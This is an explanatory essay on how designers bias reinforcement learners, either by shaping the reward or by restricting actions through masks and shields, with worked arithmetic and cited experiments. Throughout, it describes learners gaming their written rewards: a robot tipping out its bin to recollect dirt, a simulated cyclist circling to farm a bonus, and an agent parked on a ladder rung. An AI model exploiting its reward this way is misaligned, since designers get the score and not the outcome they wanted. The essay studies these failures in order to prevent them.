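# Shaping the reward or restricting the actions: two ways a designer's knowledge biases a learner

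## How a designer's knowledge enters through the reward or through the permitted behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, learns by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a move. For a cleaning robot, the state is a set of sensor readings and the action is a turn of the wheels. The learner's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

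The return is the sum of the rewards from one run. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Both the environment and the policy may be random, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The aim of training is therefore to raise the average return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) writes this average as J(π) for a policy π.

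Before training starts, the designer must choose what earns reward. The reward function R, called the written reward below, is the formula that turns events into a score. It may differ from the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the written reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

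The designer also settles, often without noticing, which policies the learner can carry out at all, given its actions, its access to the world and the mathematical form of its policy. These policies make up the permitted set P. Learning then comes down to one line:

> chosen policy = the policy in P with the highest return J under the written reward R

Shaping changes the reward, R, which can change which policy is best. Restriction changes the permitted behaviour, P, and therefore which policies the learner can choose from.

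### The same knowledge in two places

Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a simulated rider to cycle to a goal, and they used the reward to build in the knowledge that it helps to face the right way. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods that feed outside information to a learner, describes the experiment. The agent was originally rewarded only on arrival, and it learned faster when the designers added a reward for cycling towards the goal. They could instead have kept the original reward and reduced the set of possible rides by limiting the steering so that the bicycle never turned far from the goal. Extra reward can also come from a person during training. In Sophie's Kitchen, another experiment in the review, a person watches an agent bake a cake and punishes it for leaving out the eggs.

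Restriction takes more varied forms, and designers do not always think of it as a way of giving advice. The simplest form is removing actions. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define "action space shaping", by analogy with reward shaping, as changing the available actions to make learning easier. In competitions to train agents for the video game Minecraft, entrants removed the "sneak" button because the task did not need it, and often "backward" too, because agents wasted training time jittering back and forth. Some kept "attack" pressed all the time, which helped the agent learn to gather resources. Others replaced free camera movement with turns of a fixed size. If the fixed turn is too large, the agent may be unable to aim at a particular spot, however long it trains.

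Removing an action rules out every policy that uses it in any state. With four actions and ten states, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. Removing one action from every state leaves 3^10, or 59,049, which is less than 6% of them.

An action mask is more selective, since it can forbid an action in some states and allow it in others. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the usual construction. The policy assigns each action a number l, and the action's probability is exp(l) divided by the sum of exp(l) over all actions. The mask adds log m to each number, where m is 1 for an available action and shrinks towards zero for an eliminated one. Since log 1 is zero, the available actions keep their numbers. For an eliminated action, log m falls without limit, so its probability goes to zero and the probabilities of the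 available actions rise proportionally. If one of three equally likely actions is masked, the probability of each of the other two rises from one third to one half.

According to *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), some action masks encode task knowledge, for instance that harvesting is pointless before any goods exist, while others allow only actions that are safe according to a model of the system's dynamics. The extreme case is a rule that allows only one action in a given state. Bignold and colleagues describe a robot-soccer experiment in which the designer gave the defending team two such rules, roughly "if you are far from the ball, go to it" and "if you are near it, kick it". The team did better than one without the rules.

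In robotics, engineers often restrict the learner by writing a controller in advance. The learner can add only a limited correction to the controller's output, so P contains the engineer's behaviour and behaviours close to it. A milder restriction lets the learner choose targets and leaves a conventional controller to drive the motors. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) describes this setup on the four-legged robot ANYmal, where the learner outputs joint positions and a standard feedback controller moves the joints towards them. The paper treats designing a robot's action space as choosing such a controller.

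The form of the policy also restricts what a learner can do. If a policy must be a weighted sum of sensor readings or a decision tree of limited depth, no reward can produce behaviour that the form cannot express. File and network permissions similarly restrict software agents, which run commands on a computer. An agent can still issue a command to overwrite a protected file, but the operating system refuses it, so no policy that depends on the overwrite can succeed.

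A designer can also steer the search without changing the reward R or the permitted set P, by setting the learner's starting values or supplying demonstrations of good behaviour.

Most working systems mix these routes, and the contribution of each is hard to guess beforehand. *Automatic Environment Shaping* undid design choices one at a time in standard robot benchmarks. On one task, the fully designed version scored 7,554. The score fell to 5,237 when a sparse reward replaced the shaped one, and to 67 with the original, unshaped actions. Looking only at the reward function would therefore miss most of what the designers had put into this task, though the reward could well matter more than the actions on another.

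### Restriction bias and preference bias

Machine learning researchers had names for this contrast before it was taken up in reinforcement learning. A program that learns from examples has to make assumptions about cases it has not seen, which researchers call its bias. A *restriction bias* rules out some hypotheses altogether, while a *preference bias* keeps them all and ranks them, for example by putting simple ones first. The terms are usually credited to Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), but Dietterich had already listed "restricted hypothesis space bias" and "preference bias" as the two general forms in an earlier survey, also titled *Machine Learning*.

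Mitchell's chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives the example of a program that learns on which days Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six weather attributes distinguish 96 kinds of day, so there are 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) ways to sort the days into good and bad. The program may describe the good days only by fixing some attributes and ignoring the rest, which limits it to 973 of those ways. It can represent "sunny and warm" but not "sunny or cloudy", so it cannot learn the second rule from any number of examples.

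What the designer gets in exchange is speed, and a theorem by Blumer and colleagues, which Dietterich sets out, puts a figure on it. Let H be the set of hypotheses the program may choose from. A hypothesis in H that fits all the training examples will have an error rate above ε with probability less than δ, provided the number of examples is at least

> (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln |H|)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Take ten yes-or-no features, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure. If H contains only conjunctions ("this feature and not that one"), 140 examples are enough. If H contains every possible rule, the formula asks for 7,128, which is more than the 1,024 distinct inputs that exist. The saving is large, but it is worth having only if some conjunction is close to the truth.

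That condition is the main reason teachers of the subject have tended to favour preference bias. Course notes by Riddle (1999) compare two classic algorithms. ID3, which builds decision trees, can represent every hypothesis but searches them incompletely, from simple to complex. Candidate-Elimination searches its whole space, but that space leaves out some hypotheses. The notes call a preference bias, like ID3's, "more desirable", and add that a learner can have both kinds.

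The analogy with ID3 is too loose to show that shaping is better than restriction. ID3 prefers short trees but builds a longer one when no short tree fits the examples, so the data can override the designer's preference. In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the data. A badly chosen bonus changes what counts as success, and more experience only makes the learner better at earning it. (Potential-based shaping, which bases the bonus on changes in a score attached to states, is an exception because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.) No amount of training corrects a mistaken restriction either. The old argument about which bias gives way to evidence therefore does not settle the choice, and it is more useful to ask what harm each kind of mistake does.

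### Two ways to lose value

Measure every policy by its true value, meaning how well it serves the true objective. The best policy anywhere is the best that the machine could carry out with no restriction at all. The shortfall of the policy that training actually selects then splits into two parts:

> true value lost = (best true value anywhere − best true value in P) + (best true value in P − true value of the policy chosen)

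The identity holds because the middle quantity cancels. Neither bracket can be negative. The best policy in P cannot beat the best policy overall, because P is a subset of all policies, and the chosen policy cannot beat the best in P, because it belongs to P. The first bracket is the *loss from exclusion*, the value lost when P leaves out the best policy. The second is the *loss from distortion*, the value lost when the written reward ranks the wrong policy in P highest.

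The written reward does not appear in the first bracket, so changing it cannot recover what a restriction has excluded. The permitted set appears in both brackets, and shrinking it can never reduce the loss from exclusion. It can raise or lower the loss from distortion, depending on whether the policies removed were better or worse than the one the learner chooses instead.

For example, a robot cleans a flat and earns reward for the dirt it collects, but its owner wants the flat both clean and undamaged. The robot could follow one of four policies, and the figures for each are invented.

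| Policy | What the robot does | True value | Dirt collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleans the whole flat, moving furniture to reach under it | 10 | 6 |
| B | Does the same, then tips out its bin and collects the dirt again | 7 | 9 |
| C | Knocks over plant pots and sweeps up the soil | 0 | 8 |
| D | Cleans only the open floor | 8 | 5 |

With no ban, P contains all four policies, including the best one, which has a true value of 10, so the loss from exclusion is zero. The robot picks B, which collects the most dirt. B has a true value of 7, so the loss from distortion is 3.

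Now suppose the designer forbids the robot to move or tip anything. This removes B and C, as intended, but also A, because A moves furniture. Only D remains, so the best true value in P is now 8 and the loss from exclusion is 2. The robot picks D, so the loss from distortion is zero. The ban reduces the total loss from 3 to 2.

Its advantage depends on how good the remaining policy is. If D had been worth 7, the two arrangements would have tied, and if it had been worth less, the owner would have done better to accept the robot that empties its own bin. With only one policy in P, the robot would also behave the same way under any written reward, so the designer has in effect programmed it by hand.

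If a designer knew about B and C and could describe both exactly, either method would work. Rewarding the state of the flat instead of the dirt collected would make A score highest. Banning only B and C would do the same, because A collects more dirt than D. But designers seldom know that much, and one who bans tipping out the bin without having thought of the plant pots still permits C.

This arithmetic assumes that the learner finds the highest-scoring policy in P. Training often stops short of it, and the second bracket then also includes the true value lost to incomplete search. This makes experiments on restriction easy to misread. In a simple task where an agent had to reach a goal with tank-like controls, Kanervisto and colleagues found that it learned more slowly the more buttons it had. In the Atari driving game Enduro, however, agents with all 18 joystick actions outscored agents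 with only the nine that the game uses, although the extra actions allowed nothing new. The best available play and the reward were the same in both versions of Enduro, so the gap must come from how training went rather than from exclusion or distortion. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) likewise describes action space shaping as hard to tune and sometimes harmful.

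An incomplete search can also benefit the owner. A robot that never discovers the trick with the bin, or the soil in the plant pots, settles on A, while a more thorough learner with the same reward and the same permitted set finds B. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true and written rewards rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the written one kept rising.

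## The case for restricting what the learner can do

People who favour restriction usually begin by arguing that the reward should specify what the designer wants done, and that knowledge of how to do it belongs elsewhere. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard version of this advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where they write that the reward is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise it might learn to take pieces at the cost of losing the game.

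In a footnote, Sutton and Barto name the initial policy and the initial value function, which is the learner's starting estimate of the return it can expect from each state, as better places for such knowledge. Neither changes the reward R or the permitted set P. A chess program could start with high estimates for positions that control the centre, and experience would lower them if they were wrong, whereas a mistaken ban would stay in place whatever the learner experienced. The advice therefore supports keeping know-how out of the reward, but it does not recommend restriction, and putting know-how into the permitted set needs a further argument.

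The same chapter nevertheless uses a restriction in passing. In its example, a robot that collects empty drink cans can search, wait or recharge. Sutton and Barto leave out recharging when the battery is high because it "would always be foolish". This doesn't reduce the reward the robot can earn, since recharging a high battery earns zero and changes nothing, while waiting also keeps the battery high and sometimes brings in a can.

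Restriction can also guarantee that a learner takes or avoids a particular action. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, point out that reward shaping does not let managers enforce or forbid an action in a given situation. They expect staff to trust a system more if managers have that control. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks in chess, notes that a finite penalty only discourages an action. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows that no fixed penalty is enough if the potential gain from the action has no upper limit.

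Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) also argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that if a separate component enforces the safety rules, engineers can check that component without understanding the learner. For a self-driving car, they would put the speed limit and red lights into the enforced rules, and use the reward to encourage arriving quickly and driving smoothly.

### The economists' version

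Economists have asked a similar question about when an employer should forbid activities instead of paying for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides time between the employer's task and personal business, such as private phone calls. The employer can allow or ban each kind of personal business but cannot limit the time spent on it, because a ban on private calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of working hours.

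The employer pays a commission α on measured performance. If the measure is noisy, a high commission makes the worker's income uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk has to be compensated for that. The best commission is therefore

> α = p / (1 + r × σ² / s)

where p is the value to the employer of an hour's work, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and s is how strongly working time responds to the commission. The commission is higher when working time responds more readily to it, and lower when the measure is noisier.

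A low commission in turn makes bans more attractive. The worker keeps doing each kind of personal business until another hour of it is worth no more than the commission, α. In an invented example, an hour's work is worth 8 to the employer, and t hours of personal business are worth 12t − t² to the worker. With good measurement and a commission of 6, the worker spends 3 hours on personal business. Those hours are worth 27 to the worker, more than the 24 the employer would have gained from work, so the employer should allow them and can pay a lower fixed wage in return. With poor measurement and a commission of 2, the worker spends 5 hours on the same business. Those hours are worth 35 to the worker but would have been worth 40 to the employer, so a ban is better.

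Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that employers use constraints most where performance is hard to assess. They suggest this explains why bureaucracies have so many rules, and why a salesperson on commission has more freedom than an official on a fixed wage.

The parallel with reinforcement learning is suggestive but loose. In this model, the banned activity benefits the worker but does not improve measured performance. A learning program is trained only on the written reward, so it has no private business to pursue, and its designer fears behaviour that raises the score. The paper does include an example of such behaviour, a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. However, its main remedies for distorted effort are weaker incentives and a different division of tasks between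 workers.

A closer parallel is a later model, in Balmaceda's *Job Design and Incentives* (2011), where firms narrow jobs to stop workers gaming the performance system by working hard at well-rewarded tasks and neglecting the others. In this model, unlike in Holmstrom and Milgrom's, firms have less reason to narrow jobs when tasks are closer substitutes. Both models assume that the employer knows the full list of tasks, which a designer worried about unforeseen exploits does not.

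### How masks and shields work

A mask affects both what the learner does and what it learns. Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón illustrate this in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* with a policy that chooses among four actions. Each action has a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the learner picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. The training step then moves each score in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with that score. For the chosen action, the gradient is 1 minus its probability, and for every other action it is minus that action's probability:

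> gradient without a mask = (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

Now suppose the third action is invalid. With the mask on, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and the same training step gives

> gradient with a mask = (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The zero means this step does not adjust the third action's original score. The learner never takes the action, but it does not learn to avoid it either.

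Huang and Ontañón also prove that the masked update is a proper policy gradient, meaning it points in the direction that increases the masked policy's return. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a large negative constant. Both operations are differentiable, which is all the standard theorem requires.

To build a mask, someone must work out which actions to forbid in each state, which can be difficult when the harm comes several steps later. A shield is a component that computes these restrictions by planning ahead. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer supplies a safety rule in a formal language and a rough model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds all the states from which the system can stay safe whatever happens next. The shield permits only actions that are sure to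 lead to one of these states.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between those limits, the learner can look for the schedule that uses the least energy.

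The shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to pick from, so it acts as a mask. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second form also works on a policy that is already trained. For continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that project an unsafe action onto the safe range.

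When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must decide what reward to give the learner for proposing it. If the learner receives the reward earned by the safe substitute, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. If it is punished instead, it may learn to stop, but this isn't guaranteed. Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield has to stay on after training in either case. Many designers choose the punishment, which adds reward shaping to the restriction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) observes that this changes the goal of the optimisation.

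Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. The learner therefore loses as little from the restriction as the designer's knowledge allows. A rough model will still rule out some actions that would have been safe.

### The same knowledge as a mask and as a penalty

In their main experiment, Huang and Ontañón gave a learner the same knowledge in two ways, through the reward and by restricting its actions. They used μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which the agent sends a worker to harvest resources and bring them back to base. The agent earns 1 point for each harvest and 1 for each return, in games of at most 200 steps. Each action has eight parts, and the first selects the map square of the unit to command. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can use, so a random choice of square is valid 12.5% of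 the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

One group of agents had a mask that let them choose only valid units to command or attack. The others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action. In a further test, the agents trained with a mask ran without it. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the table shows the average return at the end of training over four random seeds.

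| Treatment of invalid actions | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask in training, then removed | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

Masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map. Agents trained with a penalty matched that only on the smallest map with a penalty of −0.01, and on maps of 10×10 and larger, no penalty produced a return above 1. Masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map, while agents with penalties needed roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps on the 10×10 map.

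The penalties failed in different ways. With a penalty of zero on the largest map, agents named an invalid square about 198 times per game, which is nearly every step. With −0.01 or −0.1, they learned to avoid invalid squares almost entirely, as intended, but still harvested almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the largest penalty, −1, did worst because it discouraged exploration.

Removing the mask after training lowered the return on every map, to 33.5 on the smallest and about 17 on the two largest. The agents still did far better than penalised agents on the three larger maps. On the 24×24 map, however, they now spent about 150 steps per game commanding squares with no usable unit, because masked actions receive zero gradient and training had never lowered their scores. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic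 Job Shop Scheduling*, raise the same problem in factory scheduling and also try training the policy to avoid infeasible actions.

Adding a restriction late can also hurt performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield performed better than agents given one only after training. Both results suggest that a learner should train under the restrictions it will have in use.

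### What the masking experiment measures

These results show how restriction affects ease of learning, but they don't test whether it is the safer way to use a designer's knowledge. μRTS discards invalid actions, so banning them excludes no policy of any value and removes no exploit. The best policy and its return are the same with or without the mask, so the whole difference between 40 and 1 comes from how well the learner searched for a good policy during training.

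Even the return of 40 depended on how the agent searched. Huang and Ontañón also tried a faulty version of masking, which chose actions with the mask but computed the gradient without it. On the smallest map, its average return was 59.6, because the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest there too. The correctly masked agents did not learn this, although they had the same actions available. But the faulty version's policy changed abruptly, and it learned slowly on the largest map, where it took 49% of the training time to reach 40, compared with 18% for correct masking.

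The mask also gave the agent more information than the penalty did. It marked every valid unit before the agent chose, whereas the penalty gave feedback on only one choice, after the agent had made it. On the largest map, an agent picking squares at random would need 288 attempts on average to hit a valid one. Some of the mask's advantage may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the ban itself.

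*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) calls penalties for invalid actions "fundamentally flawed" as a way of learning, because a penalty mixes a fixed fact, whether the action is valid, with a noisy reward. In the paper's model, the learner starts without a mask and receives validity as a separate signal. Whether an action is valid depends on a weighted sum of d known features, and each attempt reveals the exact value of that sum. A learner that avoids every action it can already work out is invalid makes at most d invalid attempts, however many actions there are.

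This learner starts with no banned actions, yet it avoids most of the trouble the penalised agents had. The exact signal is a strong assumption, but the case matters in practice because a designer may be unable to supply the mask. Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where checking whether a single change meets the constraints can take extensive simulation.

### Actions that were possible but unwanted

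A fairer test would forbid actions that are effective but that the designer doesn't want. In one of several such experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot in a 9×9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. They compared an unshielded learner, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a learner with a post-posed shield and penalties for the actions the shield corrected. The learner with large penalties never reached the maximum reward, while the other two did. Only the shielded learner avoided unsafe actions throughout training.

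In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of the rules without affecting the score. These results support the claim about guarantees better than the μRTS experiment does, because a crash is a real event and a penalty comes only after it has happened. In the grid worlds, however, the shield was built from a precise model of the environment, which designers often lack. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for some such model the main drawback of their method.

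Stappert and colleagues offer the most useful recent evidence, because they used masks to impose rules of thumb that might be wrong. In the first of their three business problems, a car paint shop, the learner stores cars in a buffer and tries to retrieve them with as few colour changes as possible. Some masks enforced provably optimal moves, such as retrieving a car that matches the current colour. Another enforced a plausible but unproven rule, to store each car behind one of the same colour. Compared with no mask, the full set of masks roughly halved colour changes with the largest buffer but made almost no difference with the smallest.

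In the second problem, the learner had to keep a company's electricity use below a limit by switching off the air conditioning, which the law allowed only three times a day. It made a decision every 15 minutes and found out only at the end of the day whether it had succeeded. Without a mask, it solved 0% of the test cases after a million training steps. With a mask that allowed it to switch off the air conditioning only when the forecast load was high, it solved up to 100% with perfect forecasts and up to 61% with moderate forecast error.

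The unmasked learner could have carried out every one of those successful policies, so its failure is again a failure of search. An untrained learner that switches off half the time uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half, and then can't respond to the peak. It may never have a successful day to learn from. The mask also had to be fairly strict to help. With thresholds of up to half the load limit, the success rate stayed at 0%.

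In the third problem, the learner ordered stock, paying to store unsold goods and losing money when stock ran out. One mask kept its orders close to those of a standard rule, and the other kept them at least as large as the rule's. That rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become very expensive, but it is a poor guide when they are cheap. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item and delivery times varied, the average cost was 8.31 without a mask and 7.93 with the better mask. When a lost sale cost the same as storage, the average cost was 3.27 without a mask and 3.56 and 3.79 with the two masks. The masks caused a loss from exclusion in this second case because they ruled out orders that the unrestricted learner used to good effect.

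The stock results are less certain than the others, because gaps of a few per cent could partly reflect luck in training. Stappert and colleagues also did not give the learner the same rules of thumb as penalties or bonuses, so they compared restriction only with no advice. In all three problems, the written reward had no obvious exploit for the masks to remove.

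## The case for shaping the reward and leaving every behaviour open

The case for shaping is that the learner can recover when the designer is wrong. A bonus or penalty makes some behaviours more attractive than others, but the learner can still try all of them, and a large enough true reward will outweigh a misleading bonus or penalty. If a restriction rules out the best behaviour, the learner will never discover it, however long it trains.

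Banning the cleaning robot from moving furniture ruled out policy A, which had a true value of 10, and left policy D, worth 8. Suppose the designer instead sets the reward to a policy's true value minus 1 point for each piece of furniture moved. If A involves moving one sofa, it scores 9 and the robot still chooses it. If A involves moving three pieces, it scores only 7 and the robot chooses D, just as it did under the ban. The penalty therefore has to be small compared with the differences in true value between policies, and designers can easily misjudge this.

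### Bonuses that a learner can collect again and again

The best-known misjudgement comes from the cycling experiment in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). Klassen (2016) quotes their account of it in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

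Klassen reduces the problem to a short road on which every step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so one of each earns 1 in total. With no time limit, a cyclist can repeat these two steps forever and earn more than the 100 at the goal.

The cleaning robot could have the same problem. Suppose the designer wants it to visit every room, and scores each policy by its true value plus 1 for each doorway the robot crosses. Policy A crosses 4 doorways and scores 14. A policy that shuttles through one doorway 20 times cleans nothing, so its true value is 0, but it scores 20. Halving the bonus would fix this only because the battery limits the robot to 20 crossings, which gives shuttling a score of 10 and A a score of 12. If the battery lasted for 25 crossings, shuttling would score 12.5, which is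 again higher than A.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a small reward for a means to the goal can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

- the common state, with a reward of 0;
- the means, which the agent must pass through to reach the goal, with a reward of −1;
- the goal, with a large reward M.

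In the first two states, the agent can either stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, while a move from the means to the goal always succeeds. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state. The aim is the highest average reward per step, and the best policy is always to move on, which earns

> average reward = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

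With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.97. Now suppose the written reward for the means is 1 instead of −1, which is still a hundredth of the reward at the goal. Staying at the means forever earns 1 per step, while always moving on earns an average of 0.99 per step, because the agent spends 98% of its time waiting in the common state. A learner that maximises the written reward therefore stays at the means, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

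Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing a state's reward with its value, meaning the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. If the written reward is a weighted average of the two, a learner will get stuck at the means however small the weight on value, provided M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. They point to an agent trained with a learned reward function on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that the player climbs on the way to a key.

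### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids these traps. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

> bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The bonus rewards progress and charges the learner for going back.

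Over a whole run, nearly all of these bonuses cancel. If a run starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

> [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After N steps, the sum is γ^N × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

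Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make an inferior policy optimal.

In the doorway example, suppose the hall has a potential of 0, the kitchen has a potential of 1, and γ = 1. Entering the kitchen adds a reward of 1 and leaving it adds −1, so a round trip adds nothing. Shuttling through the doorway 20 times now scores 0, while policy A scores its true value of 10 if it finishes where it started. A round trip still adds nothing with γ = 0.9, because entering adds 0.9 and leaving one step later adds −1, which is discounted to −0.9.

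A potential also removes the trap in the three-state example. With γ = 1, the learner earns a bonus when it arrives at the means but nothing extra for staying there. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because it makes the best possible return from every state zero, which would make learning easy. So an estimate of value can be very useful as a potential even if it would be harmful as a reward for being in a state.

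Klassen describes one way to make such an estimate for an agent that crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which approximates the total penalty still to come. Trying to move towards the goal brings the agent roughly 0.8 squares closer on average, so the bonus averages about 1 and cancels the step penalty. Trying to move away scores about −2 in total. The agent can therefore start to tell good moves from bad ones before it first reaches the goal.

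Designers need to take care over how runs end, because the leftover term γ^N × Φ(s_N) depends on the state in which a run stops, and the learner can influence which state that is. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of zero, moving to the first gives a total of 100 + 10γ, and moving to the second gives 1,000γ. The learner therefore prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

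Grześ shows that counting the potential as zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit, solves the problem. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the learner has built up. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Dropping the bonus on the final step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end may have unequal potentials too.

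Because the shift is the same for every policy, it also preserves the ranking of policies within any permitted set. A designer can therefore put some knowledge into a mask and some into a potential, and the potential will not change which permitted policy is best. A guarantee about only the best policy overall would not ensure this, because the mask might have removed that policy.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't repair a flawed reward. When the cleaning robot was rewarded for the dirt it collected, the bin-tipping policy B scored 9 and policy A scored 6. A potential adds the same amount to both scores, so B still leads by 3. Putting A ahead requires a change to the reward that can alter the ranking, which brings back the risks of ordinary bonuses.

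Some advice is also hard to express in this form. Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling describe the need for a well-defined potential function as a limit of the method. A designer may know that braking is wise in one situation without being able to score every state a car might be in.

### Rewards for limited learners

Preserving the ranking of policies matters most for a learner that can find the best one. A learner with less time or foresight may do better on the true objective if its reward differs from that objective.

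Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, later joined by Jonathan Sorg, developed this idea by studying reward functions that evolve. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary of the work, evolved rewards often cover means as well as ends because this speeds up learning. Biologists use a similar argument to explain why animals seem to have a built-in desire for food and play, which serve evolutionary fitness only indirectly. An animal rewarded only for its number of descendants would get that feedback far too late to learn how to feed itself.

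In an invented example, a robot has enough battery for five moves. A dusty room worth 10 is four moves to the left, and a crumb worth 1 is one move to the right, so the robot can't get both. It chooses each move by adding up what it could earn in the next two moves. If its reward is the true objective, it calculates 0 for going left and 1 for going right, so it goes for the crumb and ends with 1.

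The designer now adds a potential that rises by 2 with each move towards the dusty room, with γ = 1. Two moves to the left score 4. Fetching the crumb scores at most 1, because the robot loses 2 by moving away and can at best regain that by returning. The robot therefore goes left and ends with a true value of 10. A robot that could plan all five moves would have gone left without the bonus.

This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the return from a whole run. When a robot adds up the rewards from only two moves, the sum still includes the potential of the state it would reach after them. Grześ removes this same term at the end of a run, and he notes that planning methods need it to be non-zero.

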